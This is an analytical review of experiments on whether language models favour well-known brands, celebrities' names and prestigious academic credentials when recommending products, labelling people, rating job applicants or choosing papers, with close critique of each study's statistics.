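Chu and Hou ran a test of this kind on skincare. Each prompt listed ten moisturisers, cleansers, exfoliants or sunscreens, one from a real brand (CeraVe, Paula's Choice or EltaMD) and nine from invented brands such as PureGlow Essence and HydraSync Therapy. They discarded any invented name that returned more than 100 Google results or that led an LLM to describe specific products. All ten products had the same ingredients, the same price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. In the prompt, they described the shopper as a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin and asked for one recommendation.

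GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered in English and in Chinese. They recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while random choice would have selected it about 67 times. These trials are mostly repetitions of a few prompts about three brands, so they show that the preference is very stable but don't establish that it would hold for any famous name.

The rational ranker described earlier would also use the name to break a tie, so this preference is not necessarily an error. But the models gave every shopper the same answer, so nine products with equally good specifications got no recommendations.

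### How small a lead beats the name

Chu and Hou next gave the models pairs of products, one real and one invented, and varied the quality of each. The table shows how often the models chose the real brand.

| | Invented brand has good specifications | Invented brand has bad specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Real brand has good specifications | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Real brand has bad specifications | 3.0% | 96.7% |

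When the real brand had both the name and the better specifications, it still lost 4.2% of the time, so the models evidently made some choices that neither the name nor the specifications explain. The 3.0% is no higher than that background rate, so it doesn't show that the name overrode the specifications.

The next experiment improved the invented product on one attribute at a time, with 9,220 valid trials in all. These are the invented brand's win rates:

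| Attribute | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Larger advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% (0.1 stars higher) | 75–77% |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% (10% lower) | 79–82% |
| Number of reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% (twice as many) | 87–90% |
| Ingredients | 4.2% | 77.3% | 77–86% |

The threshold of about 0.075 stars comes from drawing a straight line between the first two rating results and finding where it crosses 50%:

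*(50 − 6.0) / (64.3 − 6.0) × 0.1 = 0.075 stars*

By the same method, the name had the same effect as a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. No trial used a lead between 0 and 0.1 stars, so the lead that exactly offsets the name could be anywhere in that range. A shop that shows ratings to one decimal place couldn't display a lead of 0.075 stars. The smallest lead a shopper would normally see, 0.1 stars, outweighed the name more often than not when results from all three models were pooled.

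A preference worth only 7% of the price can decide every choice between otherwise equal products. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, using selling lines instead of brands. They added a line such as "Only a few left in stock" to one of two matched products, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. In six test conditions, the model chose the product with the added line at least 95% of the time at equal prices, yet the premium needed to cancel the preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. A choice rate near 100% is therefore a poor measure of a preference's strength. They also object that Chu and Hou estimated the price value of marketing language by comparing separate experiments. That objection doesn't apply to the brand threshold, because the name competed directly with the price or rating in the same trial.

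A threshold in stars also depends on how heavily the model weighs ratings. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports over 80,000 shopping trials with 17 LLMs. People's choices shifted by 5 percentage points in response to ratings and by 9.4 in response to prices. Cues of these kinds shifted the LLMs' choices much more, sometimes by 90 points or more. If even a tiny difference in rating nearly decides a model's choice, the model may strongly prefer a brand that is worth only 0.075 stars to it.

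### One threshold for three different models

The models differed widely, and the pooled threshold of 0.075 stars doesn't apply to Claude Sonnet. At the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini 3 Flash, but only 22% with Claude (11% in English alone). With larger advantages, the invented brand's win rate with Claude levelled off at about 42%, so it didn't reach half at any advantage tested.

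Claude usually chose the real brand when the competing product was better only in its rating, but not when the competing product had better specifications overall. Across the three models, the real brand won only 3.0% of the trials in which its specifications were worse overall, so even if Claude accounted for every win, its rate would be about 9%.

These results also fit poorly with the fixed name bonus described earlier. The first tenth of a star raised the invented brand's rate from 6.0% to 64.3%, a shift of about 3.3 in log-odds. If each tenth counted equally, a second would raise the rate to about 98%, but it reached only 77%. Pooling explains some of the shortfall because Claude lowers the average, but Claude's own rate also levelled off. The models seem to respond more to whether a rating lead exists than to its size. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* similarly suggests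 that LLM shoppers consult a dominant cue first and give other cues less weight when it is available.

For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, then, the name worked much like a tie-breaker, but for Claude it also outweighed a modest amount of contrary evidence. Newer models may follow either pattern or neither. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that models' shopping choices differed between providers and between successive versions of the same provider's model.

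### Why "1.2% of the variance" is misleading

Chu and Hou also had the models rank ten products while varying a product's brand, quality and place in the list. Quality accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank, list position for 6.5% and brand for only 1.2%. The average ranks, however, suggest that brand matters more than its small share of the variation implies.

| Quality | Real brand | Invented brand |
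|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low | 9.61 | 9.98 |

At medium quality, a well-known name raised a product about four places out of ten. Quality explained most of the variance because the experiment included products good enough to always come first and others bad enough to come nearly last. If Chu and Hou had tested only medium-quality products, quality would have explained none of the variance and the brand's share would have been far larger, so the 1.2% they found for brand depends on the products they chose as well as on the models.

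The share also depends on how rare famous names are. The published average ranks give the 1.2% if a tenth of the observations came from the real brand. They would give about 3% if there were equal numbers of real and invented brands.

A product indistinguishable from nine others would have an average rank of 5.5, so the medium condition was probably close to another tie. Near-ties are common in real shopping because people often filter by price and rating before asking for a recommendation.

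### Is it a preference for the known brand?

Each list of ten contained only one real brand. GPT-4o-mini generated the invented names, which resemble one another, so CeraVe may have stood out for reasons unrelated to its reputation. The paired trials mostly resolve this concern, because the real brand faced only one invented brand at a time and still won at least 94% of the ties.

The models may penalise unknown names more than they favour CeraVe, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Chu and Hou reply that a strong penalty would take a large advantage to overcome, whereas a small advantage was enough. They also repeated the experiment with USB-C cables and AA batteries, and found that an invented brand with 0.1 extra stars won 43.4% of trials against Anker cables but 67.3% against Duracell batteries. They argue that a general penalty on unknown names should not depend on which famous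 brand is the opponent.

The first reply rules out only a large penalty for unknown names. Adding half a point to CeraVe's score affects a choice in the same way as subtracting half a point from its unknown rival's, so trials that always pair a known name with an unknown one cannot distinguish a bonus for the first from a penalty for the second. The difference between Anker and Duracell is better evidence that the known brand matters. But the cables and batteries also had different invented competitors, and a model may give ratings more weight for one product than for the other.

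The Chinese results make a penalty on unknown names somewhat more plausible. When Chu and Hou asked the models in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in only 0–20% of the lists, yet it won every valid Chinese trial against the invented brands. Either a brand needs very little recognition to win when the products are identical, or the models were penalising the invented names. Testing real but obscure brands, or products labelled only with codes, would help to distinguish these explanations. The difference matters to new companies because a penalty on unknown names should fade once a model has learned of the company, whereas a bonus for fame would keep favouring the largest brands.

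Each product also had its own "brief neutral description", so the name was not quite the only difference between them. Rotating the descriptions among the brands would rule them out as a cause.

### Cables, batteries and a search step

The experiments on cables and batteries tested whether the pattern is limited to skincare, where shoppers can't easily judge quality before they buy, and found that it also holds for these products. With identical specifications, the models recommended Anker or Duracell in all 213 valid trials that listed ten products. In paired ties, the invented brand won at most 1.7% of the time, less often than in skincare. The thresholds were 0.07 stars for batteries and 0.13 for cables, so a 0.1-star lead was not enough to beat Anker in most trials.

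The advantage disappeared when a search step kept the famous product from reaching the LLM. Many shopping assistants search a catalogue first and pass only the best matches to the model. Chu and Hou built a minimal version of this search, which ranked ten products by how closely their text matched the shopper's request. The real brand ranked 8.5th on average. When the search passed on all ten products, the LLMs chose the real brand in 180 of 180 trials, but when it passed on only five, the real brand was never among them. Commercial search systems are more elaborate and may rank famous brands higher.

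A seller can also overcome a famous brand's advantage by changing only the product description. When Chu and Hou added an invented clinical trial to the unknown product's description, that product won 73% of paired trials. The famous brand recovered almost completely when all nine rivals made such claims.

### Other controlled tests of brand names

*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) tested a brand name change in a simulated online shop. LLM agents acting as shoppers gave a Neutrogena product 468 likes over ten rounds. With the brand changed to the fictitious "Neutrovia" and everything else the same, the product got 332 likes, or 29% fewer. The test isolates the brand name, but it covers only one product, and "Neutrovia" looks like a knockoff of Neutrogena, which could put a shopper off more than an ordinary unfamiliar name would. The agents were also built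 to imitate human shoppers, so if real shoppers are loyal to Neutrogena, the agents were meant to reproduce that loyalty.

Kireyev's hotel-booking study is less tightly controlled but involves real competitors. Of the 23 LLMs whose choices depended on more than the order of the options, 11 preferred all five hotel chains to comparable independent hotels, and 7 still did after Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. Models from the same developer were no more alike in which chains they preferred than models from different developers.

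After the neighbourhood controls, GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was worth roughly 0.4 points on the ten-point guest rating, or 0.2 stars out of five. The conversion is rough because the weights for brands and ratings come from slightly different versions of the analysis. The preference was more than twice the pooled skincare threshold, even though the rivals were real hotels that the model might also have known. Wyndham is best known for budget and mid-priced hotels, so prestige doesn't explain the preference very well.

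### Popularity bias before the brand experiments

Concern that recommender systems favor famous products predates LLMs. A system has popularity bias when it recommends popular items more than its users' tastes justify. Conventional systems learn from past clicks and purchases, which are mostly of popular items, and their recommendations then bring those items even more clicks.

Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, tested whether LLMs worsen the bias toward popular films. They showed each model the films that a person had watched and asked for ten more. They measured bias as the average log popularity of the recommended films minus that of the watched films, so zero means no bias. GPT-4 scored 0.39, which means that a typical recommended film had about 1.5 times as many ratings as a typical film the person had watched. Claude 2.1 scored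 0.38, and two conventional systems scored 0.63 and 0.96. GPT-3.5, at 0.68, was the only one of the four LLMs to score above 0.63.

The LLMs favoured popular films, but mostly less strongly than conventional systems did. They were also much less accurate. For 8% of users, GPT-4's ten suggestions included a film from the user's held-out viewing history, compared with 41% for the best conventional system.

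Later papers describe the comparison in opposite ways. Chu and Hou cite Lichtenberg and colleagues as finding that LLMs have more popularity bias than conventional systems, which reverses the finding. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) describes LLM recommenders as less biased than traditional ones, which matches the published numbers. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes from the models' errors that they still have a popularity bias, though this bias could still be smaller than that of other systems. Lichtenberg and colleagues didn't hide or swap any titles, so their study cannot show whether a film's name got it recommended.

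Chu and Hou also cite *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024) as evidence that LLMs favour global brands. In that study, four LLMs filled in blanks in sentences about brands, and tended to associate global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. But the prompts also labelled each brand as global or local. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues removed the names and kept the labels, the association grew stronger in seven of eight comparisons. Much of the effect therefore came from the label rather than from recognising a name such as Nike. In a separate test with equal prices, three of the four models usually suggested a local brand when the shopper mentioned their home country.

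### Known brands are not all promoted equally

Comparing CeraVe with PureGlow Essence does little to show how a model chooses between two brands it knows. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then asked them to recommend brands and pick one. The most common pick differed from the most commonly named brand in 26 categories. For example, models most often named Nike but picked Brooks for running shoes, and named Chrome but picked Firefox for browsers. A model's recommendations usually included the brand it had named, but the model picked that brand from those lists only 37% of the time, little more than the 30% expected by chance.

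The name a model produces most readily does not always win, as Nike's loss of its place shows. Parikh traced the change through three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The largest shift came when developers trained the models on pairs of answers, one marked as better. This raised the probability that the models would choose their eventual pick over the default brand by 11 to 24 percentage points, although the training data Parikh searched contained almost no examples involving those brands. Parikh suspects that the models learned a general preference from the other LLMs that had judged the answers.

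Models' preferences vary with the subject. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models leaned towards critically acclaimed films, and that public visibility did not fully explain the preference. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Gemini favoured American brands and places, while DeepSeek's choices were more balanced.

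*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM recommendations with measures of brand fame. The researchers asked six LLMs for up to five brands in each of five categories, 40 times per model and category. A brand's salience to consumers had little systematic relation to how prominently the models recommended it. Disney Cruise Line almost never appeared, while the less salient Viking did well. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand online, which may reflect current interest as much as fame.

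Some household names never appeared in the models' lists, including L.L.Bean for hiking jackets and Craftsman for cordless drills. The models did have information about these brands. When Malthouse and colleagues described a shopper's needs in language taken from L.L.Bean's marketing, without naming the brand, L.L.Bean appeared in 88.5% of the lists.

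## Famous people's names on ordinary applicants' profiles

A celebrity's name on a job application reveals little about the applicant, who is probably someone else, whereas a brand name on a moisturiser identifies its maker. Ji and Rzepka (2024), in *Fame Bias*, point out that nearly 4,000 people in the United States share the name Michael Jordan. An LLM that rates one of them highly because of the basketball player has mixed up two people. Claude's promotion of KRAS could be defended as a use of relevant knowledge, but this error can't be, because the remembered facts are about someone else.

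Ji and Rzepka, at Hokkaido University, ran an early test of what they call fame bias. They replaced the names of people in short stories and reasoning questions with either famous names (such as Taylor Swift or Joseph Stalin) or ordinary ones. GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long superseded, usually became less accurate when the names changed, and famous names lowered accuracy more than ordinary ones did. But accuracy on a story-completion test doesn't show whether fame helps or harms the person with the name.

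### One text, five names

Wang and Song ran a more closely controlled test on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They chose 995 people with heavily viewed biographies on English Wikipedia and wrote short texts about an ordinary person, into which they could insert any name. Each celebrity had up to four substitutes. For the singer Sheryl Crow, a set might look like this (the substitutes are invented):

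| Name in the text | Type | What it keeps of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Sheryl Crow | Celebrity | Everything |
| Sheryl Benton | Same first name | Hints of gender and age |
| Megan Crow | Same surname | Any hint of family origin |
| Sheryl Crew | Near miss | All but one letter |
| Carol Whitmer | Synthetic | Region and gender |

If hints about gender, age or ethnicity caused an effect, the names Sheryl Benton or Megan Crow should produce some of it too. The near miss tests whether a name that only looks familiar is enough to produce the effect.

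When Wang and Song asked the models about the names alone, the models recognised between 93% and 99% of the celebrities. They also answered that they recognised some of the synthetic people, from 5% for Claude to 20% for Gemini, so the substitutes are not perfectly unknown.

### Contradictory texts and silent ones

Some of the texts contradicted the celebrity's biography, for instance by describing the person as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave only a detail such as joining a community choir. The models were prompted to label the person's occupation, age bracket and country from what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer "cannot determine" if the text gave too little information.

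No model gave a remembered label when the text contradicted the famous person's biography, but this doesn't show that evidence in a prompt always overrides a name. Zhang and Li found that Claude models gave the textbook answer about genes in 36% of runs even after the researchers had reversed the data. The two cases differ because a gene's name refers to one gene, so data that disagree with the textbook must be wrong or surprising, whereas a plumber called Sheryl Crow can simply be another person with that name. The text also stated the plumber's occupation outright, while the gene answers required an analysis.

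When the text left out the requested attribute, GPT gave the celebrity's real occupation 17.0 percentage points more often under the celebrity's name than under a synthetic one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 for country. Claude and Gemini returned "cannot determine" every time. In one text, the only details were that Sheryl Crow liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, and GPT labelled her occupation as entertainment.

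GPT assigned 359 labels to celebrities' names on texts that didn't support any of them. Of these labels, 354 were true of the celebrity, so someone checking them against an encyclopedia would have accepted nearly all of them.

The results for substitute names are clear evidence that the remembered labels depend on recognizing a particular person. GPT produced none of these labels for names that shared only a celebrity's first name or surname, and it produced them about 1% of the time for near misses such as "Sheryl Crew" for Sheryl Crow. Yet when given the near misses on their own, GPT connected 79% of them with the right celebrity, so that association was evidently not enough for it to treat the name as the celebrity's.

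Wang and Song also report that the effect was zero for celebrities GPT had failed to recognise, but this is weaker evidence because there were only 14 of them. If each had the same 17% chance of getting a remembered label as the other celebrities, there would still be about a 7% chance that none of the 14 got one.

The effect depended more on whether a person's fame was sustained than on how famous they were. GPT gave the remembered occupation 30.7 points more often for people whose Wikipedia traffic stayed high through the year than for synthetic names. The difference was 7.3 points for people whose traffic came in a single month's spike. Total page views made no clear difference, but this comparison covers a narrow range because everyone in the sample was famous. Perhaps long-lasting fame leaves more text for a model to learn from. Profession may also play a part, since the effect was 26.5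 points for musicians and 13.9 for film and television personalities.

GPT followed the instruction less well when the prompt demanded accuracy. The occupation effect rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points when the prompt warned that experts would check the labels and that inaccurate annotators would be removed from the project. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised it to 29.3. Warning that the person might only share a celebrity's name removed the effect, as did masking the name.

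### Applicants who bake bread

Wang and Song then presented similar texts as notes on job applicants. In one thin note, the applicant enjoyed baking bread and had adopted a rescue dog called Biscuit. The models, instructed to use only the note, rated each applicant's suitability for a senior leadership role in whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Average rating with an ordinary name | Change with a celebrity's name |
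|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.08 | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.70 | +0.22 |

Claude gave nearly every applicant a 5. That is reasonable for a note about baking bread, but it makes Claude's zero result hard to interpret, because scores this uniform can't show which applicants it would prefer.

Gemini, by contrast, gave almost everyone the minimum rating. Because ratings were whole numbers, its average rise of 0.28 points could mean that about 28 in 100 applicants gained one point, or that fewer gained several. Wang and Song describe the change as a 26% increase, but that percentage is large mainly because the ratings without famous names were so close to 1.

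The famous names influenced Gemini's judgement of these same applicants but never shifted its occupation or age labels towards the celebrity's real ones. A model may therefore correctly answer "cannot determine" when asked for an applicant's job and still rate that applicant more highly for having a famous name.

The ratings are averaged over all the celebrities, so they can't separate the effect of a name's familiarity from that of the person's reputation. They don't show, for instance, whether a disgraced politician's name helps as much as a respected one's.

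A celebrity's name could also affect GPT's ratings when it belonged to someone other than the applicant. Adding that the applicant had once briefly met the celebrity at an airport raised the leadership rating by 0.19 points on thin notes but lowered it by 0.25 on notes that stated the applicant's job, age, home and income. A fixed bonus for the name can't explain both changes. However, the comparison notes had no airport sentence, so the sentence itself may be responsible. Mentioning a chance encounter in a job application might make someone seem like a poor candidate, whoever they met. Wang and Song also made a version that hid the celebrity's name, but they don't report its leadership ratings.

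### Results on the held-out celebrities

Before collecting any data, Wang and Song set aside 695 of the celebrities. They explored the other 300, wrote down which effects they expected, and then tested those predictions once on the 695. Because they were testing 30 predictions, they applied the Holm correction, which limits false positives by requiring stronger evidence for each result.

| Effect of the celebrity's name | First 300 celebrities | Held-out 695 | Confirmed |
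|---|---|---|---|
| GPT gives remembered occupation | +18.6 points | +16.3 points | Yes |
| GPT gives remembered age | +17.7 points | +13.8 points | Yes |
| GPT gives remembered country | +8.1 points | +6.2 points | Yes |
| Gemini's leadership rating, thin note | +0.25 | +0.30 | Yes |
| GPT's leadership rating, thin note | +0.36 | +0.15 | No |

GPT's rating effect shrank by more than half. The published figure of 0.22 averages both groups, including the 300 celebrities whose results the prediction was based on. Effects that researchers pick out because they look large tend to be smaller when measured again, so 0.15 is the better estimate for GPT.

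GPT's effect may not be zero, even though it failed the test. The 95% confidence interval on the held-out group ran from 0.05 to 0.26, and the result failed only because of the correction. The airport meeting passed with almost the same held-out estimate and a slightly narrower interval.

Wang and Song ran each prompt only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain Gemini's result because it should affect celebrities and substitutes equally, and the comparison averages over hundreds of matched pairs. Random variation is a more plausible explanation for the result of the comparison between masked and named genes.

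### What 0.28 points would do to a ranking

The models rated one applicant at a time, so any effect on a ranking has to be inferred, most simply by sorting the applicants by rating. Suppose four applicants have the average ratings below over many runs, and a celebrity's name always adds 0.28. Each row shows what happens if only that applicant has the famous name.

| Applicant | Rating with ordinary name | Rank | Rating with famous name | New rank |
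|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 1 | 7.28 | 1 |
| B | 6.8 | 2 | 7.08 | 1 |
| C | 6.6 | 3 | 6.88 | 2 |
| D | 5.5 | 4 | 5.78 | 4 |

An applicant given the name overtakes any rival who is less than 0.28 points ahead. Given the name, B overtakes A, and C overtakes B but not A. D is 1.1 points behind C and stays last. With GPT's held-out estimate of 0.15, none of the four would move.

Ratings from a single run are whole numbers, so ties are common. Suppose Gemini gives every thin note either a 1 or a 2. Its averages then imply that 8% of applicants with ordinary names and 36% of those with famous names get a 2. If the ratings are independent, an applicant with a famous name will rank above one with an ordinary name 0.36 × 0.92 = 33% of the time, rank below 0.64 × 0.08 = 5% of the time, and tie the remaining 62%. A small average bonus can thus decide most of the comparisons that have a winner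 when the applicants are otherwise almost indistinguishable, but it would never lift one of these applicants above a rival who reliably gets a 3.

Both calculations assume that the bonus stays the same for stronger applicants, an assumption Wang and Song's results can't support. They report the effect of a celebrity's name on leadership ratings only for thin notes. Their closest result for detailed notes is that the name changed the models' income estimates by at most 0.05 of a bracket, but those notes already stated that the applicant had a modest income. Collecting leadership ratings for the same celebrities with detailed notes would show directly whether the name matters less when the evidence is better.

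### Scoring compared with ranking

Asking for a ranking could also change how much a name counts. A model that scores candidates separately can give two of them the same number, but a ranking usually has to put one ahead of the other. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge written answers, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing two directly. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85–93% of cases, but direct comparisons tied in only 2–7%. In another test, they rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the direct comparisons and 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. If a famous name works like an assertive tone, it should matter more in a ranking than Wang and Song's ratings suggest.

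The result of a direct comparison is also hard to predict from a small difference in scores. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times by each method. The average gap between a pair's scores was 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other, about the size of the celebrity bonus. In direct comparisons, the models still often picked a consistent winner, but on some pairs their choices were close to random.

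*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash assess fictional freelancers for a project, both by scoring them out of ten and by ranking them in groups of three. Too little experience lowered a freelancer's score by 2.25 points, while having worked for a large company instead of a small one raised it by only 0.04. First names that suggested a woman or an Arab man made almost no difference to the scores. In the rankings, education, these first names and the prestige of past employers all had more influence relative to the other features. The employer result is relevant here because the profiles named the companies, and some, such as the insurer AXA, are well known.

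Hoffmann and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and there are two reasons for caution. First, they measured each feature's weight as a share of the total. The shares of experience and reputation fell sharply in the ranking task, so the other features' shares would have risen even if their effects had stayed the same. Second, the ranking prompt they printed is identical to the scoring prompt, which asks for one freelancer's score, so it is unclear what instructions the model received.

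Other evidence on format comes from names that suggest a demographic group rather than a celebrity. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, found that 14 models slightly favoured minority applicants for charitable aid when rating them separately, but placed some groups slightly lower when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage with five newer models and didn't find it. Their hiring results rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but their lending and triage results are too imprecise to do so. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 places, at least as much as any name effect they measured.

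Allowing ties may matter more than the choice between scoring and ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran let the models give equal ranks, and the models tied every set of profiles that differed only in the applicants' names, hobbies or neighbourhoods, but no set in which the profiles varied in quality. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compared pairs of résumés that were identical except that one lacked a section of additional information. Seven of nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal when ties were allowed, but the models overwhelmingly chose whichever résumé came first when ties were forbidden.

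Chu and Hou's prompt for the ten identical moisturisers also forced a choice by asking for one recommendation. Allowing ties would show whether the models still rank CeraVe above its invented rivals when they don't have to choose.

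## Prestigious authors, venues and publishers attached to the same text

A research paper or news article gives a model much more to judge than a note about baking bread, so researchers can test whether names still matter when the model can read the work itself. They keep the text fixed and change the details attached to it, such as the authors, the journal, the publisher or a statement of how eminent the author is.

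Only some of these changes involve names. A listing for a paper often includes its citation count and its authors' h-indices (a researcher with 20 papers that each have at least 20 citations has an h-index of 20). These are structured features, like a hotel's guest rating, and a model can compare 767 citations with 60 without parametric knowledge. A conference name such as "NeurIPS" suggests quality only to a reader who already knows that the conference is selective. An experiment that changes both names and structured features measures sensitivity to prestige, which is broader than name-driven promotion.

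Whether a model should use such figures depends on the request. Citations matter to someone who asks for influential work, but probably much less to someone who asks which paper best answers a research question.

### Ten papers with rearranged credentials

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, wrote 250 queries on 25 topics in computer science and gave eight LLMs ten candidate papers for each query. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, year, citation count, venue (the journal or conference that published it), and authors' names, affiliations and h-indices. Each model had to recommend the paper that best addressed the query. The researchers then repeated every query with the same titles and abstracts in the same order, but with different credentials.

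In one version, the researchers swapped credentials between prestigious and obscure papers. For a query about sentiment analysis, one paper came from a leading conference and had 767 citations and an author with an h-index of 167. They swapped these details with those of a paper from a little-known outlet, which had 60 citations and a highest h-index of 7. In the other version, they inflated the credentials of middling papers. They raised one paper's citations from 22 to 110 and its highest h-index from 4 to 77.

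The recommendation changed in 39.2% of cases after a swap and in 21.7% after inflation. The last column below compares how often each model chose an inflated paper with the rate expected from random choice.

| Model | Changed after swap | Changed after inflation | Inflated papers chosen, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 0.92 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | 0.92 |
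| gemini-3-flash-preview | 26.9% | 15.5% | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | 1.14 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | 1.10 |

These rates combine results from three prompts, two of which told the models to ignore prestige. With the plain prompt, swapping changed 44.2% of recommendations overall, ranging from 21.2% for gpt-5.4 to 73.6% for Llama.

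### How many recommendations would have changed anyway

Jinadu and colleagues ran each prompt once, at default settings that leave some randomness in the answers. They report no repeat of the original condition, so they have no measure of how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They argue that any change must come from the credentials because the content is fixed, but that holds only if a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

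The inflation results put a limit on the noise. A real difference between two conditions can only add to the average of their noise floors, so the average floor for the original and inflated prompts can't be much above 21.7%. If the swapped prompts are no noisier than the inflated ones, the swap accounts for at least 17 of the 39 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, the same reasoning gives a minimum of only six or seven points.

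The kinds of paper the models chose are better evidence, because noise moves recommendations in all directions and so should leave each group's overall share about the same.

| Paper's real standing | Top | Middle | Low | Emerging (2024–2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of candidates | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Share of recommendations with original credentials | 52.1% | 20.8% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
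| Share of recommendations after swap | 32.5% | 29.0% | 20.2% | 18.3% |
| Share of recommendations after inflation | 49.1% | 22.8% | 12.0% | 16.1% |

The top papers lost almost 20 points after the swap, although their abstracts were unchanged. With nearly 6,000 recommendations per condition, that drop is far too large to be noise, so the credentials had a real effect. Inflation changed 21.7% of recommendations, but the top papers lost only three points. Many of those changes must have cancelled out or stayed within a group, as would happen with noise.

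The experiment had no version without credentials, so it can't show exactly what share the top papers would earn on their abstracts alone. That share presumably lies between 32.5% and 52.1%.

### Did the recommendations follow the prestige?

Only some of the recommendations that the top papers lost went to the papers that had acquired their credentials. The middle group gained about as much as the low group. Jinadu and colleagues also gave every paper a prestige score and found that only 40.9% of the changes after a swap went towards a higher score. If prestige made these models more likely to recommend a paper, more than half of the changes should have gone towards a higher score.

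The 40.9% figure depends on how the paper that the model abandoned is scored. If a model moves from the 767-citation paper to the obscure one that now has its credentials, the new choice ranks far above what the first paper now displays, but exactly ties with what it displayed when the model originally chose it. The published definition leaves some doubt about whether the current or original credentials are used for the comparison. About 4% of the changes after swaps were exact ties, compared with practically none after inflation, which suggests that the original credentials are used. In that case, even a model that followed the credentials perfectly would often be recorded as making a tied choice rather than a step up, so 40.9% is only weak evidence against attraction, though it would be strong evidence if the current credentials were used.

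After inflation, 68.2% of the changes went towards higher prestige. Jinadu and colleagues call this direct evidence of attraction because only one paper in the list had inflated credentials. However, they say that random choice would pick an inflated paper 25.6% of the time, which implies two or three such papers in each list of ten. The models picked an inflated paper 27.1% of the time, 1.06 times as often as chance, and gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 fell below chance.

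The inflated papers' 27.1% share of recommendations should be compared with the same papers' share before inflation, rather than with chance, but the study doesn't report that earlier share. The models tended to pass over middling papers even before anyone altered them. If the inflated papers began with the middle group's average popularity, they would have won about 18% of recommendations before inflation, and the rise to 27.1% would be substantial. But the whole middle group won only 22.8% after inflation, so either some inflated papers came from other groups or one of the figures is wrong.

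It also doesn't show whether credentials matter mainly when candidates are nearly tied. The change rate after a swap ranged from 15.7% for queries about attention mechanisms to 57.8% for text summarisation. The lists for attention mechanisms may more often have contained one paper that clearly answered the query, but nobody measured how closely matched the candidates were.

### Venue names, printed figures and author identity

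To find out which credentials mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three of the small models. All ten candidates had the same title and abstract, and only the credentials differed. The venue's prestige received 35% of the total weight, the authors' median h-index 29%, their highest h-index 19%, the citation count 14% and affiliation 3%. The model had to recognise the venue's name to judge its prestige, the strongest single signal, but the h-indices and citation count, which the prompt gave as numbers, together received more than 60% of the weight.

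None of these signals was strong in absolute terms. An increase of one standard deviation in venue prestige multiplied the odds of a recommendation by about 1.24. All five signals together gave a McFadden R² of 0.033, where zero means that they don't help predict the choice. This is surprising, since the ten texts were identical and the models had little else to base their choice on. In the equivalent test with skincare, the models chose the famous brand every time.

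In an appendix, the researchers tried to find out whether a recognisable author adds anything beyond a high h-index. They added a sixth predictor, "author_score", which raised the R² only from 0.0327 to 0.0344. But this score just sorts the highest h-index into five bands, so it can't test recognition, because a famous researcher and an unknown one with the same h-index get the same value. A test of recognition would need a prompt that shows a famous name and an unknown one beside identical figures.

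### Famous names without the figures

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of the author's name. They gave four LLMs the full text of 330 recent economics papers and asked for a rating from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is). Each paper appeared once without an author, once under each of ten leading economists' names and once under each of ten randomly generated names, with no h-index or citation count.

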